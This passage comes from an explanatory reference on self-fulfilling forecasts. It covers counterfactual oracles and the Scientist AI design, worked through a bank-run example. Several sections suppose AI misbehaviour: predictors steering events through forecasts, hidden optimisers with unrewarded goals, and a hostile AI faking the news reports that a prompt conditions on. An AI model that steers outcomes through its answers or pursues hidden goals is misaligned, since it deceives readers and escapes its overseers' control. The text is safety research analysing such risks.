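So far, we have assumed that only the newspaper has a model. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle predicts the price assuming that nobody will see its own forecast but that people will see the other oracle's. It therefore has to predict how the market will respond to the other forecast, and that forecast depends on how the market will respond to its own. The two forecasts are in equilibrium only at a fixed point, which the design was meant to avoid.

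The bank example shows how training could lead there. Suppose two newspapers each hide their forecast one time in 50, using separate random draws, and depositors react to whichever figure they can see. When the first newspaper hides its forecast, the second publishes 98 per cent of the time. The first newspaper's model therefore learns from a world that a forecast has influenced. If both models forecast $p$, and the chance of a run with no forecast is 30 per cent, each learns to forecast

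$$0.98\,f(p) + 0.02\times 0.30.$$

Starting from 30 per cent, the forecasts fall to about 10.7 per cent. If the event had a 70 per cent chance when nobody heard the forecast, the forecasts would rise to about 89 per cent. These are nearly the same values that ordinary retraining reaches, even though each newspaper followed the rules.

If both newspapers used the same random draw, they would hide their forecasts in the same months, and both models would learn the unheard chance. Two newspapers could easily arrange this, but it would be difficult to coordinate among every company, trader and government with a predictor, especially if some keep their predictors secret.

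Asking a model to predict a world in which it was never built doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. People who want a forecast enough to ask for one will look for a substitute, so the model may predict that they build another oracle. That oracle would also predict a world in which it was never built, and so on. Rubi and Johannes expect the answers to pass back along this chain until they reach a fixed point or the model runs out of computing power.

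Hiding the forecast also doesn't stop trading programs from anticipating it. Copies of a model tend to answer alike, so each can still use its own choices as evidence of the others' choices when the forecast is hidden. Asking about the past doesn't prevent this either, since an earlier predictor with similar training might already have been publishing at the time.

Because of these indirect routes, Hubinger and colleagues came to want predictions of worlds that contain no powerful AI at all. Excluding only hostile AI would be enough to avoid imitating one, but forecasts could still be self-fulfilling, because a friendly predictor can also anticipate another predictor's answer. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on events that would have held AI back, such as a disaster at chip factories, a sharp rise in the price of computing, or even a nuclear war that some researchers survive.

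The earlier calculation limits this approach as well. A capable hostile AI could fake the news reports in the prompt, and Hubinger and colleagues assume that in the worst case it would produce exactly the reports that people condition on. If the model assigns a probability of 0.1 per cent to such an AI already existing and 0.01 per cent to the reported disaster, the reports then have a 91 per cent chance of being fake. The reports can therefore safely describe only worlds to which the model assigns a much higher probability than it does to a hostile AI already being present. The minimum safe probability rises as AI systems become more capable and falls when the prompt asks about an earlier period, which is another advantage of predicting the past.

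Predictions about a world without AI would also be less relevant to ours. Rubi and Johannes note that such a world might still produce good research on how to make AI safe, but it wouldn't produce good policies for delaying dangerous AI. In the newspaper example, that world would have no trading programs and no automated customer service to calm or alarm depositors, so readers would learn less about their own bank from its bank runs. Rubi and Johannes also know of no way to train a model for this counterfactual. The newspaper can hide forecasts at random and record what happens, but it can't remove AI from the world for a randomly chosen month to do the same.

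### A predictor that never counts its influence

All of these methods describe an artificial world to a model that may be able to account for its influence in the real one. *Consequence-blindness* would instead be a property of the model itself. A consequence-blind predictor never considers the effects of its forecast when choosing it.

Asking a counterfactual question doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore the effects of its answer. Rubi and Johannes compare it with asking somebody whether Harry Potter would beat Superman. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may choose an answer to impress their real friends. Similarly, a model could describe the month without a forecast and still slant its description to influence real depositors. In their view, a counterfactual oracle is safer only to the extent that the counterfactual makes it consequence-blind.

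Specifying exactly what the predictor would have to ignore is hard. Hubinger and colleagues give a list, which they don't claim is complete, that includes influence through readers, through other AI systems that anticipate the forecast, through correlations with similar systems, and through changes in what people ask next. They consider giving the predictor a causal decision theory, so that it weighs only what its choice causes and disregards what the choice reveals about similar systems. A stricter "lonely" version also disregards effects that pass through other agents, such as the depositors. But nobody knows how to make a trained network adopt either theory, and Hubinger and colleagues doubt that "decision theory" is the right way to describe how a predictor relates to its forecasts.

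Developers could try to remove the model's knowledge that it exists, so that it can't take its own influence into account. Rubi and Johannes would prefer this to training on hidden answers, because a model that doesn't know it can affect the world is easier to prevent from doing harm. But developers would have to find and delete that knowledge inside the network, or censor the training data so thoroughly that the model couldn't infer it. Even a sentence like "machines can make predictions" might be enough for the model to infer that it exists.

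They also suggest, more practically, asking the model to predict a world in which something much simpler has replaced it. The newspaper might ask what would happen if a fixed table of historical averages supplied its forecasts. If the table gives 30 per cent, the answer under the bank-run function is 24.6 per cent. There is no further feedback to calculate, because the table doesn't react to anything, and the imagined world still has newspapers and nervous depositors in it. The answer is still wrong once printed, since printing 24.6 makes the chance 19.5 per cent. The choice of table also affects the answer, so the predictor must have no say in it.

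An experimenter could partly check whether a model is consequence-blind by asking it the same question several times, each time stating a different number of people who will read the forecast. A consequence-blind predictor's answer shouldn't change with that number. A model that passed could still be taking into account its influence through other predictors, or could behave differently when the stakes were higher.

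### When the unheard forecast is the useful one

Suppose the newspaper overcomes all these difficulties and gets an honest forecast of what would happen if nobody heard the forecast. The table shows what happens when the newspaper prints that figure. The first three rows use the bank-run function with different chances of a run in a month without a forecast, and the other two use earlier examples.

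| Depositors or regulators | Chance if nobody sees a forecast | Chance after printing that figure |
|---|---|---|
| Bank-run function | 5% | 8.5% |
| Bank-run function | 30% | 24.6% |
| Bank-run function | 70% | 71.8% |
| Regulators step in at 50% | 80% | 20% |
| $f(p) = 0.19 + 0.8p$ | 5% | 23% |

In the second row, depositors find the printed figure of 30 per cent mildly reassuring, which lowers the chance to 24.6 per cent and makes the forecast 5.4 points too high. The newspaper might print 24.6 as a correction, but that would lower the chance again, to 19.5. Further corrections would give 15.5, 12.7 and 11.2 per cent and end at 10, which is accurate once printed. These corrections improve both the forecast and the bank's prospects. In the third row, corrections would raise the forecast from 70 to 90 per cent and worsen the bank's prospects. If the newspaper kept printing the unheard figure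 of 70, the chance would barely change.

The unheard forecast works best in the regulators' case. No figure is accurate once printed, but a forecast of 80 per cent gives regulators the information they need, the chance of a run if they do nothing. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out more generally that when we ask an oracle to identify risks, we want its predictions to be self-defeating. The newspaper's public record would look terrible, because runs would follow only a fifth of its 80 per cent forecasts. If regulators lost confidence and stopped acting, the warnings would start to come true. The newspaper could show that its forecasts are sound by publishing its results for the hidden months.

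The last row is the most misleading for depositors. A reader who sees 5 per cent and leaves their savings in the bank faces a risk more than four times as large. The unheard forecast still has an advantage over retraining, which in this example raises both the printed figure and the chance of a run to 95 per cent. The counterfactual oracle never learns from visible months, so its forecast stays at 5 per cent and the chance of a run at 23 per cent.

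Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this kind of error by training a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, using only hidden forecasts. If people could see a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 with its forecast hidden therefore made 7.8 after a visible forecast of 6, while a visible forecast of 10.5 would have been exactly right. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on visible ones. Under this rule, even a perfect prediction of the profits companies would make with their forecasts hidden has a root-mean-square error of about 4.4 once the forecasts are visible, and more training can't reduce it.

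Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to the whole approach because anyone who asks a question and reads the answer knows that the assumption "I never learn this answer" is false. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the answer describes the wrong world. He prefers to report a range from the forecast that would hold if nobody heard it to the fixed point that repeated corrections would reach. For the bank with a 30 per cent chance of a run when no forecast is given, that range is 10 to 30 per cent.

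His objection is right about depositors, who want to know what will happen to their savings, but it is weaker for a regulator, who is still deciding whether to act and needs to know what would happen if it didn't. In other cases the difference may not matter. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if giving an answer doesn't change which answer is best. If readers of the second row only want to know whether a run is more likely than not, the answer is no at both 30 and 24.6 per cent. In the regulators' case, the right answer changes from yes to no once the newspaper prints it.

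An editor deciding whether to publish needs two figures: 30 per cent if nothing is printed, and 24.6 per cent if "30" is printed. The difference measures how much influence the forecast would have. Training on months when the forecast was hidden can supply only the first figure, because the second depends on what happens after depositors read the forecast, and a counterfactual oracle is never scored on those months.

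## How does Scientist AI treat its own answers?

Scientist AI is a non-agentic design by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. Unlike a counterfactual oracle, it should be able to estimate the effect of printing a particular figure. The 2025 paper on it relied mainly on questions about a world without the system. The 2026 paper instead includes the released answer in the system's model of the world.

### Questions about a world without the system

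*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes in Section 1.3 that the system make predictions about an imagined world in which it "either does not exist or does not affect the rest of the world". This would prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, such as an election forecast that changes the result. Section 3.7.4 offers the method described earlier, which is to assume that somebody deletes the answer immediately, and an alternative in which a fixed precaution cancels the answer's effect.

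Section 3.7.5 adds that it is safer not to mention the system in the question. Scientist AI keeps no memory between questions, so a hidden agent inside it could learn about its situation only from the question. If the question has to mention the system, it should also state that the system is cut off from the world.

These rules are meant to leave exactly one right answer to each question. According to Section 3.7.1, several forecasts could each come true once made, so even a system that only predicts could in effect choose among them. A hidden agent could exploit this freedom, according to Section 3.7.3. In an imagined world where nobody receives the answer, the answer has no effects, so the system no longer has this freedom. It has it again if the imagined world contradicts the training data, because the probability is then undefined.

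The 2025 design also includes a second copy of the system, which estimates whether showing people the first copy's answer would do harm. To do this, it has to predict what would happen if people saw the answer. In the earlier example, where printing 5 per cent raises the chance of a run to 23 per cent, the second copy has to account for that increase, although the first can ignore it. The system as a whole still needs forecasts of its own influence, and the 2026 paper is largely about how to obtain them safely.

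### "Someone wrote X" and "X is true"

In the 2026 Scientist AI design by Bengio and colleagues, the predictor receives a statement $y$ and a context $x$, and returns $Q(y\mid x)$, its estimate of the probability that $y$ is true given $x$, rather than a continuation of a document. The newspaper could ask about "the bank has a run in March" or about "the newspaper reports a run in March", and the two statements can have different probabilities.

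To keep claims separate from facts, a program first converts every source into a record of who said what, where and when. If a newspaper article reads "the bank is short of cash", the training data record only that the newspaper printed that sentence on that date. Only direct measurements, results of computations and proven statements enter the data as facts. In one of the paper's examples, the Flat Earth Society's website claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The training data show only that the website made this claim, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether it is true.

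For most claims, the data never show directly whether they are true. Another trained component, the Explainer, therefore proposes unobserved statements that might explain a record. Whenever somebody claims X, these statements must include "X is true". The predictor estimates the probability of each statement, and training adjusts the estimates according to how well the statements explain the data. For example, a cash shortage at the bank could explain a leaked memo, a reporter's article and a rise in the bank's borrowing. A theory that contained only people's claims would need a separate explanation for each.

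For this reason, Bengio and colleagues expect the system to favor factual explanations, but they list this as an assumption. If the assumption is wrong, "X is true" could mean something like "most people would say X", and the system would again be predicting text.

The separation solves one problem from the start of this reference. A prompt that begins with the headline "Bank fails" also fits cases where the headline is a hoax, whereas Scientist AI can be given the failure itself as context. But people can still use the system as a text predictor. According to the paper, they could recover ordinary next-word prediction by asking for the probability of statements about which word comes next. A scaffold that did this and published the result would bring back the earlier problems with sampled articles.

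### Setting the answer from outside

The model of the world in the 2026 design contains a variable for every answer the system could release. Its value is the released number, or "noprediction" if the system releases nothing. This variable is separate from $Q$, the number that the predictor computes. Requirement 3.28 states that the predictor must learn to answer questions of the form

$$Q(y \mid x,\; do(\text{released}=q)),$$

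which ask how likely $y$ would be if something outside the system set the released answer to $q$.

The earlier example of a bank that may be short of cash shows how this differs from ordinary conditioning. If a reporter who has seen the accounts writes a warning that the bank is short of cash, the chance that the warning is true rises from 10 to 67 per cent. If an editor prints the same warning without consulting anyone, the chance stays at 10 per cent.

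The warning can still make a run on the bank more likely. Suppose it raises the chance from 30 to 60 per cent if the bank is short of cash, and from 2 to 10 per cent if it isn't.

| | Chance of a run with a warning | Chance of a run without one |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what the reporter wrote | 43% | 2.3% |
| Setting what the newspaper prints | 15% | 4.8% |

A depositor who reads the newspaper needs the first row, but an editor who wants to know what a warning would do needs the second, where the warning adds about 10 percentage points. If the editor used the first row, they would blame the warning for trouble the bank already had.

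Interventions also avoid the undefined probabilities that worried Bengio's group in 2025. Suppose the system always answers 10 per cent to a certain question. A predictor with this information would assign zero probability to the system releasing 60 per cent, so any probability conditioned on that release would be undefined. An intervention is a hypothetical in which something else sets the answer to 60 per cent, so the probabilities that follow from that answer can still be defined.

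Adding an intervention to a question should change only the predictor's estimates about the future. A tester can check this by asking whether the bank was short of cash last month. The answer should be the same with and without $do(\text{released}=90\%)$.

It is harder to see how the predictor would learn the effects of its answers, since its training data predate them. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. They also require every future event to share its causal mechanism with some past event. Depositors' reaction to Scientist AI would then have to resemble something in the data, such as their reaction to human analysts. If people trusted the system far more than they trust analysts, its estimates of its own influence could be badly wrong.

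### One target, several possible releases

Training aims at the Bayesian posterior, which is a prior distribution $P_0$ updated on a fixed dataset $D_n$:

$$P_n(y\mid x) = P_0(y\mid x, D_n).$$

The records in $D_n$ describe past events, so no answer can change them. By Remark 3.31, every question has exactly one right answer, provided that the prior gives the context and the data together a positive probability. With the bank-run function, the right answer is 24.6 per cent if the newspaper prints 30, 90 per cent if it prints 90, and 5 per cent if it prints nothing. These are separate questions, and answering them doesn't require a fixed point.

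The fixed point matters only when the scaffold has to choose a number to release. Definition 3.41 requires that

$$q = Q(y\mid x,\; do(\text{released}=q)),$$

so that the predictor still agrees with the number after taking its release into account. For the bank, 10, 60 and 90 per cent all qualify, and the scaffold has to choose among them by explicit, audited rules. If no number qualifies, it can release the one that comes closest. In the regulators' example that number is 50 per cent, even though the chance of a run would then be 20.

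This condition uses the predictor's estimate of how people will react, not their real reaction, so it guarantees only that the released number is consistent with the system's own estimates. The earlier model that underestimated depositors' reactions could pass the test in Definition 3.41 and release its forecast of 6.5 per cent, although the forecast would be wrong once printed.

Events after a release can't affect the current training run, but developers may add them to a larger dataset for a later one. The effect should differ from the ordinary retraining described earlier, in which printing 50 per cent moves the next forecast to 47.6. If the new records include the printed forecast, the next predictor can learn that a forecast of 50 leads to runs 47.6 per cent of the time, without changing its estimate for months with no forecast. It would still need records of months with other forecasts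 to learn the rest of the response function.

### Comparing release with silence

Before the scaffold releases a number, it checks how much harm the release would do. Designers choose a harmful event $H$, and Definition 5.9 measures the increase in its log-odds compared with releasing nothing:

$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H\mid c,\, do(\text{released}=q)) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H\mid c,\, do(\text{released}=\text{noprediction})).$$

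Here $c$ is the context and $\operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the increase reaches a threshold $\alpha$, the system withholds the number. Log-odds make the measure sensitive to changes in the probability of rare disasters, since an increase from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000 counts about as much as an increase from 50 to 67 per cent.

Suppose that the harmful event is the run itself.

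| Released forecast | Chance of a run | Increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.75 |
| 60% | 60% | 3.35 |
| 90% | 90% | 5.14 |

With a threshold of 1, the system could release only the 10 per cent forecast, and with a threshold of 0.5 it would release nothing. If the chance of a run without a forecast were 30 per cent instead of 5, releasing the 10 per cent forecast would make a run less likely, so that forecast would pass with any threshold above zero.

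The comparison separates the harm the release adds from harm that would happen anyway, so the system can still forecast a failure it wouldn't cause. But it treats silence as the safe choice, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis. In the regulators' example, the chance of a run is 80 per cent without a forecast and 20 per cent after a warning. The check would permit the warning but not require it, and a system that stayed silent for some other reason would count as having done no harm.

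Silence can also influence readers. If the newspaper prints a forecast every month and then stops, depositors may wonder why. The baseline should include this reaction, because the baseline is what would happen if the system withheld an answer in the real world, where people know that it exists. The 2025 question about a world without the system would leave the reaction out.

A series of releases can be harmful even if each one passes the check. With a threshold of 0.5, ten forecasts that each add 0.4 to the log-odds of a run would all be released. If their effects add up, they raise the chance of a run from 5 to 74 per cent. The paper therefore sets a second limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$, on the total harm from all releases. The check on single answers doesn't ensure that a system using the exact posterior would stay within this limit, so the paper has to assume it.

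The paper also defines the released number inconsistently. In Definition 5.9, $q$ is a fixed point, at least approximately. Definition 5.11, which describes the system that the safety theorem covers, instead sets $q = Q(y\mid x)$, the predictor's estimate when the question doesn't mention a release. That estimate depends on what the predictor predicts the newspaper will print. If it predicts that the newspaper will print nothing, the estimate is 5 per cent, and printing that figure makes the chance 8.5 per cent. If it assigns equal probability to every figure from 0 to 100, as in one of the paper's toy examples, the estimate is about 49 per cent, and printing that figure makes the chance about 46 per cent. The proof of the theorem works with either definition, but only the first gives readers a forecast that allows for its own effect.

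### Training with no stake in the outcome

A predictor that can forecast the effects of its answers has the knowledge needed to steer events. The design relies on consequence-invariant training to avoid giving it an incentive to do so. Under Requirement 3.36, the loss, the update rule and the choice of checkpoint may not favour a predictor because of what its released answers cause, or what anyone predicts or wants them to cause. A newspaper would break this rule if it kept whichever version of its predictor had the best record on published forecasts.

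The rule still allows training on questions about consequences. Training can penalise a predictor for wrongly estimating what would happen if the newspaper printed 90 per cent, but not for causing a run.

Requirement 5.4 expresses a similar idea mathematically. The 2025 paper defined a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. We can look for such a preference by swapping future outcomes that the prior treats alike, while leaving the past unchanged. If $\sigma$ is such a swap and $J$ is the training loss, the requirement is that

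$$J(\sigma Q) = J(Q),$$

and that training is as likely to move from $\sigma Q$ to $\sigma Q'$ as from $Q$ to $Q'$. Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior is unchanged by every such swap. A half-trained predictor may not be, because its errors can be lopsided, so they apply the requirement to the training process and not to each predictor it produces.

The main example is a random walk. A marker on a number line moves one step left or right each round, and the system publishes the probability $q$ that it will move right. If $q$ is between 25 and 75 per cent, it becomes the true probability. A predictor could therefore steer the marker by choosing $q$ within this range, and its forecasts would always be accurate.

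Here the swap exchanges left and right. If a consequence-invariant predictor gives a 70 per cent chance of a step right when the marker is at 3, it must give a 30 per cent chance of a step right when the marker is at −3. To steer the marker to 5 from anywhere, it would have to make a step right more likely than a step left at both positions, which is impossible under this symmetry.

The predictor could still steer the marker to zero. Exchanging left and right leaves zero where it is, so the predictor may push left from 3 and right from −3. Bengio and colleagues admit that the symmetry doesn't prevent steering towards a target like this. If the predictor always gave a 75 per cent chance of a step towards zero, the marker would spend about 78 per cent of its time within one step of zero. With forecasts of 50 per cent, it would typically be about 100 steps away after 10,000 rounds. The symmetry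 would also allow the predictor to push the marker away from zero on both sides.

In a second example, the marker moves around a circle, and a random draw after deployment decides where it starts. All the positions are then interchangeable, so a consequence-invariant predictor can't favour any of them.

How much the requirement protects in practice depends on how many such symmetries exist, which the paper doesn't analyse. A bank run and a calm month aren't symmetric, because they have different causes and effects, and exchanging them would disrupt the rest of the world model. The requirement therefore gives the newspaper little assurance that its predictor won't lean towards 90 per cent rather than 10.

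### Objections and replies

A predictor that forecasts a world without itself can give wrong answers, as the example of 5 per cent becoming 23 shows. The 2026 predictor doesn't ignore itself, because it can estimate the effect of any release, but its answers can still be wrong if it estimates people's reactions badly. Bengio and colleagues describe it as "disinterested", meaning that it has no stake in what its answers bring about.

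**Training might produce a hidden optimiser anyway.** Developers can control what training rewards, but a network could still develop goals that nobody rewarded. The wording of the paper's introduction seems to allow for this. In the version dated 14 July 2026, Bengio and colleagues write that the predictor "is given no stake" in the outcomes, while on the website of LawZero, the research organisation where Bengio works, they write that it "has no stake".

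One reply, from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, is that the prior favours short theories, so a theory that needs ten extra bits to describe a hidden agenda starts out 1,024 times less probable than the same theory without one. But this argument concerns the theories in the posterior, and a trained network may differ from the posterior.

The 2026 paper's main reply is its safety theorem. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it, with the harm check in place, would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than $A_{\text{safe}}$. They group predictors into narrow bands with similar training loss. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let $C$ be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

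$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C\,R.$$

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The theorem guarantees nothing if training can multiply the share by a billion, because the upper bound is then 1.

They argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm needs many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental-health chatbot causes such harm only if its guardrail wrongly approves 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If the mistakes were independent and each had a 1 per cent chance, the chance of all 10,000 happening would be $10^{-20000}$.

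A hidden optimiser's mistakes wouldn't be independent, since one goal would cause them all. Bengio and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't assume independence, because $R$ counts dangerous predictors whatever the cause of their mistakes. That is correct, but the calculation is therefore little guide to the size of $R$. They also argue that $C$ should be small because no training signal points towards dangerous predictors. Yet a network that plans might predict better in general, and training would then favour it for its accuracy. The paper treats such accidental links as something to bound, and it provides no measurements.

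The argument for a small $R$ is also weaker for harms that a single mistake can cause. One forecast can start a bank run, so one very wrong estimate of harm could be enough.

The formal requirement may not capture the informal one. Bengio and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that a training loss breaks the symmetry if it rewards a predictor for bringing about one of two equally probable futures. They leave the exact relationship between the two requirements to future work. They also describe a loss that uses a stop-gradient to prevent forecasts about the future from changing beliefs about the past, but they haven't shown that it satisfies the formal requirement.

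The random walk suggests a possible gap. If developers rewarded accuracy after release, confident forecasts would score better than forecasts of 50 per cent, so training would favour predictors that pushed the marker. The informal requirement explicitly forbids this reward, but the mirror symmetry wouldn't expose it because the reward is the same for left and right.

**Several predictors may interact.** The paper's guarantee covers one predictor, and the paper leaves combinations to future work. In the bank example, suppose two newspapers use Scientist AI, and depositors react to the average of the printed figures, or to a single figure if only one newspaper prints. If the first system predicts that the second will print 90 per cent, its only self-consistent forecast is also 90. The harm check allows this forecast because the chance of a run would be 90 per cent even if the first newspaper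 printed nothing. The same can hold for the second system. Both forecasts are then accurate and both harm checks work as designed, but the newspapers print 90 when the chance of a run would be only 5 per cent if neither printed anything.

### What the paper proves and what it assumes

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Each question has one right answer, given the prior and the data | Follows from the definitions if the context and data have a probability above zero |
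| The Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The chance of producing a dangerous predictor is at most $CR$ | Proved, on the assumption that $C$ is finite |
| $R$ and $C$ are small for realistic harms | Argued informally |
| The trained predictor comes close to the posterior | Assumed |
| "X is true" keeps its intended meaning | Assumed |
| The exact posterior, with the harm check, stays within $A_{\text{safe}}$ | Assumed |
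| The formal requirement excludes rewards for consequences | Argued for one class of cases |

The proof of the safety theorem is only a few lines of algebra, so the case for safety depends mostly on the assumptions. An appendix gives a simpler result that does not require $C$ to be small. If training eventually reaches the posterior, and the posterior is safe with the harm check in place, then the fully trained system is also safe. This result does not cover a system that developers deploy before training reaches the posterior.

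The treatment of interventions isn't fully formal either. The language that the paper defines doesn't include questions that contain $do(\cdot)$, and Bengio and colleagues leave fixing this to later work.

The 2026 paper reports no implementation or experiments. It lists requirements for the program that turns sources into records, but gives no algorithm. The closest experimental support in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* is earlier work in which neural networks learned to sample causal models approximately from a Bayesian posterior. The causal models covered narrow domains and were short enough for a small network to generate, and nobody had yet shown how to scale the method.

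Bengio and colleagues propose asking the predictor paired questions, about whether somebody claimed X and whether X is true, to check that it distinguishes between the two. Experimenters could also search for dangerous predictors among those whose training loss falls within a narrow band. Finding many would refute the claim that $R$ is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. The full design trains a predictor from scratch, but a smaller first experiment would fine-tune an existing language model on the new kind of data and compare its safety and reasoning with those of ordinary models.

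## Who chooses when several forecasts would each come true?

Suppose Scientist AI works as its designers intend and finds that forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent would each be accurate once printed. The newspaper covers 100 similar banks. If it prints 10 per cent for all of them, about 10 will have runs, and if it prints 90 per cent, about 90 will. Either way, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated and earn the same expected logarithmic score. More data about the banks wouldn't determine which forecast to print, because the chance of a run depends on the number the newspaper prints.

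Accuracy therefore narrows the choice to 10, 60 and 90 per cent, and another rule is needed to choose among them. A neutral rule is hard to find, because rules that all sound reasonable select different forecasts. Suppose a bank has a 70 per cent chance of a run if the newspaper prints nothing. A rule that disturbs the outcome as little as possible selects 60. Starting at 70 and repeatedly correcting the forecast for its own effect leads to 90. A rule that minimises runs selects 10. The choice of rule can therefore make a difference of as many as 80 runs per 100 banks.

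### What could make the choice

If nobody designs a rule for choosing among the forecasts, the model's habits determine which one it gives. These might include a preference for simple answers, or GPT-oss-120B's tendency to take the first option in a list. Nobody would have chosen the outcome, and it would be hard to find out afterwards why the model gave one number rather than another.

The scoring rule can also determine which forecast is chosen. Oesterheld and colleagues show, in an appendix on preferences between fixed points, that a strictly proper rule never ranks 60 per cent above both 10 and 90. If all three forecasts would come true and 60 were the best for society, no such rule would select it.

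The logarithmic and quadratic rules both leave forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent tied, but developers can easily break the tie. Suppose they add 0.1 to the logarithmic score whenever the month is calm. The rule is still proper, since a forecaster that can't affect the outcome gets the same expected bonus whatever it reports. But for a forecaster that can affect the outcome, 10 per cent now beats 90. If the forecaster can also report inaccurate numbers, the bonus moves its best forecast from 97.3 per cent to about 5. With the quadratic rule and no bonus, its best forecast would be 100 per cent, which would make the chance of a run 94.6 per cent. A detail of the scoring formula can thus determine whether most of the banks have runs. Oesterheld and colleagues regard such preferences as potentially undesirable even when every forecast is accurate, because the forecaster then has a strong incentive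 other than honesty.

With repeated retraining, the starting forecast determines which fixed point the predictor reaches, and the tipping point is 60 per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a predictor that reaches a fixed point by accident isn't selecting it for any goal, such as making the world more predictable. That is a good reason to prefer accident to a hidden goal, but it does little to help the depositors if the training data happen to come from a financial crisis.

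Choosing at random would be impartial, but a newspaper that knows both forecasts would be accurate is still deciding to accept more bank runs when it tosses a coin. If it tossed a coin for each of its 100 banks to choose between printing a 10% and a 90% chance of a run, about 50 banks would have runs, 40 more than if it had always printed 10%.

The remaining candidates are a scaffold that follows a written rule and a person who decides case by case. An editor can notice circumstances that the rule's designers overlooked, but might also choose the 90 per cent forecast because it makes a better front page. Bengio and colleagues' design allows either, since it can place decisions in audited code or in human processes outside the system. Their safety argument doesn't cover people who deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm, such as a publisher who has bet against the bank.

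The newspaper could try to avoid the choice. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using a predictor that reports a fixed point only when there is exactly one and it is desirable. Weakening the forecast's influence can leave only one, as in the earlier example where the newspaper's website was down half the time and only a forecast of about 7 per cent was accurate. But somebody still has to judge whether that forecast is desirable, and the newspaper would have to give up some of its readers.

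### A written rule for the scaffold

Requirement 5.19 of the 2026 Scientist AI design covers every selection step outside the predictor. These steps include deciding whether to release an answer and which fixed point to release. Each must follow explicit, audited criteria. Those that Bengio and colleagues accept include:

- the training loss, and calibration on the fixed dataset;
- results on a fixed set of tests;
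- the mismatch between a number and the predictor's estimate of the truth after its release;
- the predictor's estimates of harm, for example by preferring the fixed point with the lower predicted chance of a harmful event.

The design deliberately prevents the predictor from making this choice. If the prior gives two fixed points the same probability, swapping them is one of the symmetries that consequence-invariant training must respect, so training must not favour either.

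For the bank, the scaffold could first ask the predictor, for each whole percentage from 0 to 100, how likely a run would be if something outside the system set the printed forecast to that number. The predictor's answer matches the printed forecast at 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The scaffold then asks how likely the harmful event would be after each of these three forecasts is released. If the harmful event is the run itself, printing 10 per cent gives the lowest probability. Finally, the scaffold compares printing 10 per cent with printing nothing, and withholds the forecast if the increase in harm reaches the threshold.

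If the chance of a run is 5 per cent when the newspaper prints nothing, printing the forecast of 10 per cent causes about five extra runs per 100 banks. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much readers gain from a forecast. None of the listed criteria measures this gain, so the designers must allow for it when they set the threshold. If the chance without a forecast is 70 per cent, printing 10 per cent prevents about 60 runs per 100 banks, and printing nothing is the harmful option.

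### When no forecast would come true

If there is no fixed point, the scaffold may release the number that comes closest to being one. In the regulators' example, it would release a forecast of 50 per cent, and the chance of a run would then be 20 per cent.

If the regulators instead step in only when the forecast is above 50, the smallest mismatch is still 30 points, at a forecast of 50, but the regulators no longer react to that forecast, so the chance of a run is 80 per cent. Printing 51 would bring them in and reduce the chance to 20 per cent, but would increase the mismatch by one point. A scaffold that only minimised the mismatch would therefore print 50, resulting in 60 more runs per 100 banks than if it printed 51.

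A scaffold that also used predicted harm as a criterion would print 51. Requirement 5.19 permits both criteria but doesn't rank them, so designers must decide how much accuracy to give up to prevent harm. Here they could avoid this trade-off by releasing two conditional forecasts instead of one number: the chance of a run is 80 per cent if regulators stay away and 20 per cent if they step in. If the forecasts affect depositors only through what the regulators do, both are accurate whatever the regulators decide.

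### Is this still a system that only predicts?

A scaffold that chooses among forecasts based on their effects is steering the world, which a non-agentic design was supposed to avoid. Bengio and colleagues agree that this is steering but reject the criticism. They reply that the harm check is meant to respond to consequences and that it applies a criterion people set from outside the system. The predictor still has no stake in the result. They also acknowledge that the whole system may be agentic even though the predictor isn't.

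This reply is partly persuasive, because people can read, dispute and change a written rule, whereas they would struggle even to find a preference hidden in a network. But the scaffold's choice of forecast can still have a large effect on what happens. In the earlier random walk, any published chance of a step right from 25 to 75 per cent comes true. Suppose the marker starts at zero and the harmful event is that it ever reaches 10. If the scaffold always releases 50 per cent, the marker is certain to reach 10 eventually. If it always releases 25 per cent, the chance falls to $(1/3)^{10}$, or about one in 59,000. Every forecast in both series is accurate. The design's symmetry prevents the predictor from steering the marker away from 10 in this way, but the scaffold's rule allows it.

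With a single forecast about a bank, the scaffold has only three fixed points to choose from, so it has much less control. It has more if it can also release approximate fixed points, which the definition of the harm check permits. Suppose it accepts any whole number within 5 points of the resulting chance of a run and picks the one with the lowest predicted harm. It would print 4 per cent when the resulting chance is 8.3 per cent. The forecast would understate the risk by about half because the scaffold used the permitted error to reassure depositors. Designers can prevent this by making accuracy the first criterion and using harm only to choose between equally accurate forecasts.

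Readers might also respond to the rule. If depositors learn that the newspaper always prints the lowest number that would come true, they may stop finding low numbers reassuring. The response function would then change, and 10 per cent might no longer be accurate. The predictor would have to account for this when estimating how people will react.

### Can the predictor check its own forecast?

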